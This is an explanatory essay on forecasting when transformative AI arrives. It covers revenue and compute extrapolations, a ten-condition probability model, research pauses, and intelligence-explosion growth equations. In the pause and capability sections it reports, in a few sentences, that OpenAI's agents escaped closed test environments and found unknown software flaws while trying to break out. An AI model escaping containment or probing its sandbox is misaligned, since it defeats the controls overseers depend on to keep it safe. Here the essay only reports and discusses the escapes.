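Erdil's main argument is that nobody knows which trend to extend. No benchmark measures the ability to automate all remote work, though people impressed by recent AI feel that little remains. He prefers to extend revenue, because customers pay for work that is useful to them. Jobs that can be done from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. Scaling this up to the whole world, and allowing for other countries having fewer such jobs, he gets about $20 trillion. If the revenue of the chip company Nvidia kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

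Erdil expects growth to slow well before then. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice since 2000 after inflation. Nvidia's annualized revenue had also risen by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter since early 2023. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries, which he considers far too pessimistic. He forecasts something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

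AI revenue has since grown faster than Erdil expected. 80,000 Hours estimates the leading AI developers' revenue at $100 billion a year. If it kept growing at the 2024 pace of 3x a year, it would reach $20 trillion in under five years. If growth instead started at 3x and slowed by 30% with each doubling, this would take more than 20 years, or about 15 if growth started at this year's 5.5x. Erdil's conclusion could still be right despite two years of very fast growth because it depends on a later slowdown, but so far growth has sped up.

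Erdil also saw no reason to expect AI companies' revenue per chip to rise dramatically before AI had automated much of the economy. In 2025, they earned only about $10,000 a year for each Nvidia H100 chip's worth of computing power, roughly the world's output per person, and that figure hadn't risen since the release of ChatGPT. This prediction looks worse than the previous one, because revenue has since grown much faster than chip sales, so revenue per chip is probably considerably higher now. The comparison is rough, because it sets a few companies' revenue against worldwide chip sales.

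Erdil also thinks that automating the world's remote work will take an enormous amount of computing power, because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as computers take on the work that human brains do well. In METR's tests so far, AI agents usually finish several times faster than people, which fits this pattern.

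Erdil therefore expects AI to overtake human work in importance around when all AI chips together can do more calculations than all human brains. He estimates that a brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second and thinks the world's chips could reach 10²⁶ in 20 years, about ten times the total for humanity. Nvidia's data-centre chips could do 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024. If that total grows 2.5x a year, as chip sales have, it reaches 10²⁶ in 2036. If growth falls to 1.5x a year after 2030, it reaches 10²⁶ in 2042, close to his median. His date depends heavily on the slowdown in chip production, as does the compute argument for a peak.

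Even if all of this is right, transformative AI could still arrive early if AI first automated AI research. Erdil doubts that this is much easier than automating remote work in general, because a researcher's job includes much more than writing code. He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He admits that his arguments against such a speedup "are not very strong".

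He expects the economic effects to come even later. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as his median date for American economic growth above 5% a year.

### Abilities that AI may still lack

A language model's parameters stay fixed once its training ends, so it can read notes from earlier sessions but doesn't build up skill the way a new employee does over months or years. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Models also need far more examples than people do. According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, a typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at 12 hours a day.

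Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) identify learning speed as one of the main obstacles in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They point out that people learn many skills over years by acting, seeing the result and adjusting. An AI system that had to learn surgery or management this way couldn't make the world respond faster, so it would need simulations or a way to learn from many attempts in parallel.

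The systems of 2026 have overcome part of this problem. A time horizon of 16 hours means that an agent can keep track of a long piece of work and correct its own mistakes. But agents attempt each of METR's tasks separately, so the results don't show whether a system would be better at a job after doing it for three months. Developers may also be able to avoid the problem by training one model on the experience of many users and then copying it, but only if they can get the data and tell which attempts went well.

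Judging which attempts went well is difficult outside mathematics and coding. The results of a business strategy may take years to appear, and even then nobody may know what caused them. Models designed useless evaluations for METR, which suggests that they still lack some of the judgment research requires. But OpenAI's agents have kept improving at real research tasks, and an ability that improves this steadily doesn't seem to need a breakthrough. The case for a separate step is strongest for choosing what to work on, because there is little sign of similar improvement there.

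Physical work is another gap, but its importance depends on the threshold. Erdil's threshold covers only remote work, so it doesn't require robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI to do nearly all valuable work, and they give a 60% chance that cheap, capable robots exist at scale by 2043 if the earlier conditions hold. Progress in robotics has often disappointed. In 2016 several major car companies said that by 2021 they would sell cars that could drive themselves in most situations, and Allyn-Feuer correctly predicted that unusual situations would make them late. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but robots still can't do the general work of a plumber or a nurse.

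Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, says large language models are very limited and aren't a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports these views from a talk he gave in Paris in September. He wants AI to understand how the physical world behaves and anticipate what happens next. His alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, builds an internal representation of its surroundings instead of predicting the next word. He notes that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch than the largest language model has from text.

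If LeCun is right, at least two steps remain. Somebody has to make a new design work, and then companies have to scale it up. If the design takes ten years on average and scaling takes another five, the mean wait is 15 years and the chance of finishing within four years is 11%. That is higher than with three equal steps but less than half the chance with a single step.

Some of LeCun's criticism of language models is hard to maintain in 2026. Xataka quotes him saying that a model has gigantic memory and retrieval but doesn't invent new solutions. Yet The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software while trying to escape from a test environment, which takes more than retrieval. This doesn't answer LeCun's deeper objection, that models don't understand the physical world,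 but transformative AI may not need human-like intelligence. A system that doubled the rate of technological progress would meet Ord's threshold even if it couldn't do simple physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit, rule-based reasoning. Coding agents already do some of this by writing and running programs. It is less clear whether connecting a language model to other software is enough, or whether the reasoning has to be part of the model itself.

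Lists of missing abilities have misled forecasters before. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who predicted in 2013 that automation would depend on programmers' ability to plan for every contingency. This was a real limit of software at the time, but models that learned from huge amounts of unlabelled data later made much of that planning unnecessary. Researchers could likewise get around the lack of continual learning without solving the problem as it is now described.

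### Ten conditions in a row

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the most extreme version of the argument from remaining steps in a paper for an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI at the time and had won prizes in forecasting competitions. The paper's threshold is AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already deployed at scale. This excludes expensive superhuman AI and cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities.

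They list ten conditions and estimate the chance that each one holds by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones do.

| Condition | Probability | All conditions so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
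| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Spread evenly over 20 years, 0.4% is a rate of about 0.02% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect substantially higher chances after 2043.

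"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" concedes that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even if every factor were 79%, the product would be about 10%. The usual objection is that the factors are correlated, because if AI turns out to be easy, many of them would succeed together.

Correlation between conditions can make it much more likely that they all hold. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is easy, and each of ten conditions has a 90% chance of holding if AI is easy and a 26% chance if it is hard. Each condition then has a 58% chance overall, about the same as the typical factor in the paper. If the conditions were independent, the chance that all ten hold would be 0.4%, but here it is 17%. Each success is evidence that AI is easy, so the conditional probabilities rise from 58% for the first condition to 76% for the second, 85% for the third and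 nearly 90% after that.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognize this problem and say they used fully conditional probabilities. They assume, for instance, that a world close to transformative AGI builds chip factories and power plants much faster than ours, but also faces more danger from war and regulation. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if they were conditioned well, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may not have raised the later ones enough. The 16% figure for running costs is the best one to check.

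They estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and that AGI has an 80% chance of needing an amount within four orders of magnitude of that. They also estimate that today's chips are about five orders of magnitude less efficient than brains, and they expect an improvement of at most two. AGI would therefore have to work with at most a thousandth as many calculations as a brain. If we treat the uncertainty as a bell curve, the chance of that is 17%, almost exactly their figure.

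Erdil, who is not optimistic about early dates, uses 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a brain. With his figure, the same bell curve gives a 79% chance of meeting the cost condition instead of 17%, which raises the final product from 0.4% to about 2%. His figure should raise the next hardware factor too, since the authors say that producing enough chips will be easy if AGI needs little computing power. If that factor is 90%, the product is nearly 4%, so changing one disputed number about the brain raises the result almost tenfold.

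Alternative routes also matter, especially for less demanding thresholds. If we drop the conditions on running costs, robots and mass production of chips, the paper's other numbers give roughly a 9% chance that AI able to learn faster than people exists by 2043, without a major derailment. Such AI might speed up science enormously even if it were too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Most of the difference between the paper's estimate and the contest judges' range therefore comes from requiring cheap AI in every kind of work.

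Doubt about the framework raises the estimate further. If there is a 10% chance that the list of conditions is badly wrong, and the true probability in that case is 30%, the overall estimate should be 3.4%, more than eight times the framework's own. An estimate below 1% requires being very sure that every route to transformative AI has been described correctly, and nobody has a track record that would justify that confidence.

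The paper is still a useful reminder that inventing AGI is only part of a transition, and that wars and shortages can delay the rest. But it is a poor guide to the arrival rate if transformative AI is defined by what AI can do.

### Slowing down on purpose

People can also lower the arrival rate deliberately, even if no technical step is missing. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on one Saturday in September (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

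The pauses have been short. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

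A pause moves probability to later years. Suppose the arrival rate is 20% a year, and everyone stops work for one year, which cuts the rate to zero for that year. The chance of arrival within four years falls from 59% to 49%. The chance within ten years falls only from 89% to 87%, because work then resumes at the old rate. To remove probability rather than delay it, a pause would have to become permanent or give people time to make a change that keeps the rate lower afterwards.

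At the same rate, six weeks without any risk of arrival would lower the chance of arrival in the coming year from 20% to 18%. If one company accounts for a third of the risk and only that company pauses, the chance falls to about 19%. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Comparing the delay with that gap is a good way to judge how much ground Anthropic loses in the race, but it is a poor guide to how far the pause delays the whole field.

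Even Anthropic, the company that paused, may lose less than six weeks of progress. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether it had just finished one round of training and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei says this will make up for some of the delay but by no means all. However, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Those transfers could slow its progress after training resumes.

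Chips can also accumulate during a pause. In the twelve-order example, effective compute normally grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, of which 0.60 comes from computing power. Suppose developers stop training and algorithmic research for a year but keep installing chips at the usual pace. When they resume, they can use the extra chips at once, so the arrival rate in the first year back is 14%, compared with 9% in a normal first year. The year-long pause delays arrival by only about five months. A limit on building chips or data centres would avoid this rebound, but it would cost companies much more than a short training pause.

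Anthropic's new waiting period could have a more lasting effect. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. If each generation otherwise took four months and the wait added directly to that time, generations would arrive about 10% less often. A 60-day wait, the low end of what Amodei recommends for the industry, would make them arrive a third less often. These reductions would be smaller if researchers used the waiting time for other work.

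Competition limits what companies will do voluntarily. The employees' statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply. He wants companies to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before release. Rules on internal use matter for the arrival rate because an unreleased model can still help its developer build the next one.

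The pauses are also evidence about how close transformative AI is. If companies stop training because their models have become harder to contain, a forecaster should lower the arrival rate during the pause but may need to raise it for the years after. LeCun, however, sees the escapes mostly as evidence of bad security. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did exactly what people had asked and that their test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". But poor design can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's agents also found unknown flaws when the company deliberately tested its strengthened defences.

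Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted in 2023 that pressure to regulate would grow as AI improved, and gave a 30% chance that regulation would derail progress towards their 2043 threshold. The pressure has grown as they expected, but delays of 11 days and six weeks are tiny compared with one long enough to derail progress towards that threshold. A forecaster who expects deliberate slowdown to keep the rate low into later decades is relying on laws and international agreements that don't yet exist.

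## How the rate changes if AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems take over AI research, the arrival rate could rise by much more than a pause in research would lower it, because each improvement would bring the next one sooner. The computer scientist I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good assumed the process would repeat, with one AI system designing a second, the second designing a third, and so on.

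If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress becomes explosive only if each system speeds up research by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next improvement. The mathematics comes from models of population and economic growth.

### Growth that reaches infinity

If a population grows by the same percentage every year, each doubling takes the same time and the population never becomes infinite. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot instead let the growth rate rise with the size of the population, because people in a larger population can copy more innovations from one another. In symbols,

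dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is the population, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. The growth rate is s·y^B, so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. Suppose B is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 years. The next ones take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and an infinite number of doublings fits into 200 years. This is hyperbolic growth.

In the 1960 curve, B was about 1, so the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left until November 2026, when the curve predicts an infinite population. That gives 1.5% a year in 1960 and 10% a year by late 2016. Actual population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half, according to Open Philanthropy. The curve failed because people had fewer children as technology advanced, so more ideas no longer led to more people.

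In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) modelled world economic output since 10,000 BCE as hyperbolic growth with random shocks at every moment, so that an epidemic, for example, could set back an important invention by centuries. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which makes each doubling take 68% as long as the previous one. In his model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047.

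The shocks turn a single date into a distribution. They could also prevent growth from ever exploding, but under Roodman's estimates the chance of that is about 10⁻⁶⁹. This figure is conditional on the model being correct, so it isn't useful to anyone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the model is wrong. The shocks may be too large, since most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, where only a fifth would be expected if the shocks were the right size.

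Recent growth has been slower than this curve implies. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, but should have taken only 13 on a smooth curve with B at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047. Starting from the actual 19 years, the curve reaches infinity around 2060.

Roodman thinks the result could mean that output will increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the world economy is unstable and could collapse. He doesn't expect infinite output. AI could bring back hyperbolic growth by restoring the feedback that broke down in the 1960s. Richer countries can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI researcher, even though they don't have more children.

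### The research equation

The research equation from the models of computing power applies here too, with A as the quality of software and E as research effort:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^γ

As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and γ how much extra effort helps, but effort no longer means computing power for experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, count research labour instead and ask what happens once AI does all of it. If software becomes twice as good, the same chips can then do the work of twice as many researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

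dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where ε = γ − β

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth again, with ε in place of B. If ε is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed ratio, and A reaches infinity after a time

T* = 1/(εcA₀^ε)

where A₀ is the starting quality. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If ε is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last and A stays finite forever.

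People usually state the same condition using the returns ratio, r = γ/β. When research labour grows by 1%, software eventually improves by r%. Under full automation, that improvement adds another r% to the labour. Each round is bigger than the last if r is above 1 and smaller if r is below 1, in which case progress fades. Since ε = β(r − 1), ε is positive exactly when r is above 1.

Chan and colleagues' central values are 1.40 for γ and 1.01 for β, so ε is 0.39 and r is about 1.39. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before.

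| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 |
| All of them | | 19.0 |

By the ninth doubling, progress is about ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Chan and colleagues treat this tenfold speedup as the result. They take the infinity that the model reaches at 19 months as a sign that it has broken down, since physical limits must eventually push r below 1.

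### When ideas arrive at random

The equation gives one date, but real research depends on when somebody, or some AI system, has a good idea. Li and colleagues rebuilt the model with this randomness included:

1. The next idea arrives after a random wait. Its rate of arrival is proportional to A^ε, so better software finds ideas faster.
2. The idea multiplies A by 1 + h, where h is the size of the idea.
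3. The rate for the following idea is then higher by a factor of (1 + h)^ε.
4. The explosion date is the sum of all the waits, which get shorter so quickly that an infinite number of them add up to a finite time.

As in the smooth equation, the explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. Randomness only makes its date uncertain, and the range of likely dates depends on how big the ideas are.

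| Improvement from each idea | Mean wait (months) | 5% to 95% range (months) | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

These figures use ε = 0.39 and an initial pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. As each idea gets smaller, the wait approaches the 16.65 months given by the smooth equation. This wait is shorter than the 19 months above because the pace rises continuously instead of only after each doubling. Many small waits average out, but if there are only a few big breakthroughs, one slow one can delay everything.

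Li and colleagues warn that their figures aren't forecasts. This matters because nobody knows how big an "idea" is in this sense, and the model doesn't include limits on computing power or data.

The arrival rate in this model rises fast. With doubling-sized ideas, the chance of an explosion is 14% in the first year after full automation. If none happens that year, the paper's formula gives a 76% chance in the second. In the models of earlier sections, the rate rose that steeply only if the forecaster was almost sure that a threshold lay just ahead.

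#### Uncertainty that doesn't shrink

Forecasts of the explosion date never become more precise relative to the time remaining. If each idea doubles the level of software, the remaining wait always averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. When software doubles every 4.5 months, that range is 10 to 32 months. When it doubles every month, the range is two to seven months, so the upper end is still more than three times the lower end.

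This matters for any response that takes a fixed amount of time. To be 95% sure of finishing a twelve-month project before the explosion, you have to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The example begins at 4.5 months, so in the model it is already too late to be that sure.

#### A delay removes the infinity

Training runs take months, and an improvement can't speed up research until developers have trained and deployed a system that contains it. Li and colleagues added a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it for research. In these models, any delay, however short, prevents the explosion at every value of r. A finite amount of research happens during each delay, so software can improve by only a finite amount before the next improvement takes effect.

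Growth can still be very fast with a three-month delay. If r is 1.39, the *logarithm* of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that has improved 16-fold would then have improved 256-fold 6.4 months later, and about 65,000-fold after another 6.4 months. By the same formula, if Anthropic's new 14-day waiting period were the only delay, the logarithm could double about once a month. Transformative AI needs some finite level of capability, so a delay like this postpones it but doesn't prevent it.

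Moving automated researchers to other work, such as safety, also gives developers more time. If developers permanently moved half of the automated workforce, the 16.65 months would become about 44. To turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth, they would have to keep raising the share they move, to 47% once software is ten times as good as today's and 85% once it is a thousand times as good.

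#### When the expected wait is infinite

Nobody knows ε, and this uncertainty makes the average wait infinite even if you are certain that ε is positive. The wait in the smooth equation is proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε doubles the wait. Values of ε between 0.005 and 0.01 are about half as likely as values between 0.01 and 0.02, but the waits are twice as long, so the two ranges contribute equally to the average. The same is true of the range from 0.0025 to 0.005, and so on down to zero. There are infinitely many of these ranges, and each adds the same amount to the average.

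The median is still short. One estimate cited by Chan and colleagues has a 90% range for r of 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues spread their belief over a curve that matches this range, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. Including the 26% chance of no explosion at all, these numbers imply the following arrival rates:

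| Time since full automation | Average chance of an explosion per year, given none before |
|---|---|
| First 17 months | 28% |
| 17 months to 5 years | 14% |
| 5 to 10 years | 3% |

As in Davidson's model, the rate falls because r is probably close to 1 or below it if years pass without an explosion. So even a model of runaway acceleration can give an arrival rate that peaks early and then drops, with a 31% chance that nothing has happened after ten years.

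### Is r really above 1?

The best evidence on r comes from past AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of research effort with the improvements that followed, and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. With β at 1.01 and the same starting pace, the smooth equation reaches infinity in 32 months at the low end of that range and in seven months at the high end. The estimates of r are based on limited data from a period when people did the research and computing power was also growing fast.

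Computing power is the main reason to doubt that the result carries over. If experiments limit research, a million extra AI researchers will mostly wait for chips. In the earlier example, research on a fixed stock of chips raised effective compute only about tenfold in ten years, because research effort consisted only of experiments. In the labour-only model, software reaches infinity in 19 months on the same chips. Results between these two extremes depend on how well labour can replace experiments.

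Suppose effort is E = L^a × C^(1−a), where L is labour, C is the number of experiments and a is the weight on labour. If C can't grow, the feedback depends on a × r instead of r. An explosion then requires a to be above 0.72 if r is 1.39, above 0.83 if r is 1.2, and above 0.53 if r is 1.9.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If useful experiments stay the same size, the same chips can run twice as many when training becomes twice as efficient, and the bottleneck disappears. But if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, their number stays the same, and the available data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict the results of some large training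 runs from very small ones, but they may learn little from small experiments about methods that only work at large scale.

Training time is another limit, since the largest runs can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but there is no direct evidence of how far that can go. Data may be a smaller problem for AI research than for most other fields, because an AI system can change some code, run it and see whether training got faster. In biology, it would have to wait for laboratory experiments. AI software could therefore improve explosively well before AI changes the physical world.

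### Has the feedback become self-sustaining?

So far the equations have assumed full automation, but people still do much of AI research. Let η be the percentage by which effective research labour rises when software improves by 1%. Under full automation η is 1, and with no automation it is zero. If staff and other outside inputs grow at a steady rate g, the long-run growth of software is

growth = rg/(1 − rη)

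Without feedback, the rate of progress would be rg, so feedback multiplies it by 1/(1 − rη). Progress is 25% faster when rη is 0.2, twice as fast at 0.5, and five times as fast at 0.8. When rη reaches 1, there is no steady rate, and progress keeps accelerating even if the outside inputs stop growing. If r is 1.39, this happens once η passes 0.72, well before AI can do everything.

If METR is right that progress at Anthropic is twice as fast as before, and AI's help accounts for all of the increase, rη is about 0.5. The feedback would then be large but not self-sustaining. But the feedback could be smaller, since new training methods and more computing power can also speed up progress.

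Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the industry, productivity gains from automation haven't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are likely approaching it. They cite *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion, because a proper estimate of r depends on how each company divides its research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and companies don't publish enough about that.

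### What the companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on automation. Anthropic's AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. With only high-level human supervision, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 and 26% in August.

The second increase is startling, but a share of the work is a poor measure of speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the same people did the rest, the company would get its work done at most 1.35 times as fast. At 90% the limit would be ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few percent, which are probably the tasks that AI finds hardest. (AI can also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, and this calculation leaves that out.)

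By mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to Li and colleagues. That would quadruple the company's research labour if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, but running time includes failed attempts and work that people have to redo. OpenAI warns that more computing power complicates the comparison and that human guidance still matters.

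GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarizes a paper by Chan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's systems as routinely completing tasks that would take the company's staff days. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own estimate that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, unless people choose the longer tasks carefully or help the agents with them.

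AI systems have beaten human experts on one problem in AI safety research, and an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see this kind of evidence as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools, no more dramatic than the move from paper to spreadsheets. Modern programming languages also let researchers get far more done than machine code did, and no intelligence explosion followed. Any difference with AI would have to come from η. AI systems appear to be taking over a growing share of the work of designing their successors, which programming languages don't do.

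If Naam is right that AI can only handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, η is smaller than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's agents are getting better at real research tasks, but a single comparison between March and October can't show whether they are improving faster than before. Publicly released models don't show much acceleration.

The fact that we haven't seen progress accelerate is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer, who sees every idea the moment it arrives, would need to tell accelerating progress from steady progress with a 5% error rate. If each idea is a doubling, the observer needs nine ideas, which take 17.3 months on average and leave 1.7 months before the explosion. If each is a 1% gain, the observer needs 130 ideas, but these take only 6.6 months and leave ten months. Real observers see only a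 few model releases and whatever the companies choose to publish.

### The wait before the feedback starts

The short waits in these models are counted from full automation, and nobody knows when that will be. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they think even the possibility of full automation within a few years should be taken seriously. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a reason to expect an abrupt change, estimating that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. If AI labour started at 1% of human research labour and grew tenfold a year, it would match human labour after two years and be ten times as large after three.

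Suppose the chance of full automation of AI research is a steady 10% a year, and an explosion always follows after the 19-month average wait. The chance of full automation within four years is then 34%, but the chance of an explosion in that time is only 22%. The explosion's arrival rate starts near zero, climbs for about three years and levels off at 10% a year. Even very strong feedback can't push it higher, because automation has to come first. So a forecaster who expects this feedback to make the arrival rate very high in the late 2020s must also expect full automation by about then.

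## How long after capable AI energy use could rise a thousandfold

An intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside data centres while the world outside still looks much the same. Some forecasters therefore ask when humanity, or whatever succeeds it, will use 1,000 times as much energy as today. Statisticians already measure energy use, so it would be easy to agree on whether it had risen that much, and software progress alone can't cause such a rise. One reader of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* wished the essay had said how fast energy production could grow, since the answer affects everything else it discusses.

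The disadvantage is that the forecast now has a second unknown, the lag between capable AI and the energy threshold. A forecaster who predicts that energy use will reach the threshold in 2050 could expect capable AI in 2030 followed by slow construction, or capable AI in 2048 followed by very fast construction.

### The 2023 debate

Participants in the debate that Habryka hosted in 2023 disagreed most about energy. The median year for the thousandfold rise was 2031 for Kokotajlo and 2177 for Erdil. Habryka marked Cotra's median on a graph without printing the year. For the remote-work threshold, their medians were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil, which correspond to 2027, 2036 and 2063. The gap between the two thresholds is therefore four years for Kokotajlo and 114 years for Erdil.

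Erdil and Kokotajlo spent very little of their three-hour discussion on this gap. Erdil said he was sceptical of arguments for wild conclusions, especially that energy use will rise a thousandfold within 10 or 20 years. He thought you could tell a compelling story for or against it, and found it hard to judge how much either should persuade him. Kokotajlo thought that building models and debating them was a much better guide than a sense that something sounds wild. He suggested discussing remote work instead, and Erdil agreed.

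Most of their reasoning is therefore about when capable AI will arrive. Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from models that estimate how much computing power AGI needs and when developers will have it. Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think such a model had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he would have agreed with Cotra about remote work. But if the model was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

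Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much work was left. Cotra thought language models were bad at learning new skills from a few examples and too unreliable on unusual inputs. She considered neither weakness fatal, but expected developers to need bigger models or more tinkering to get around them. Useful products had also arrived about two years later than she had expected. She gave a 25% chance that AI could replace 99% of remote workers within three or four years, while companies could still scale up simply by spending more. Kokotajlo's probability was about twice as high. He worked at OpenAI at the time and thought an AI engineer could make his team roughly ten times faster long before the public had a polished product.

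They also argued about Hofstadter's law, which holds that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Erdil would allow for it by multiplying the expected wait. Kokotajlo would add about three years, because he thought the law applies to plans people imagine step by step and not to trends such as Moore's law, whose slope nobody halves to allow for delays. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, and he had doubled that wait to get 2027.

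Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario that ends with superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. All three estimated the probability they would give to AGI by 2027 if events had followed the scenario up to each stage.

| Latest stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
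| Mid-2024: a general-purpose assistant that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some new games decently at once | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers are twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does almost all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

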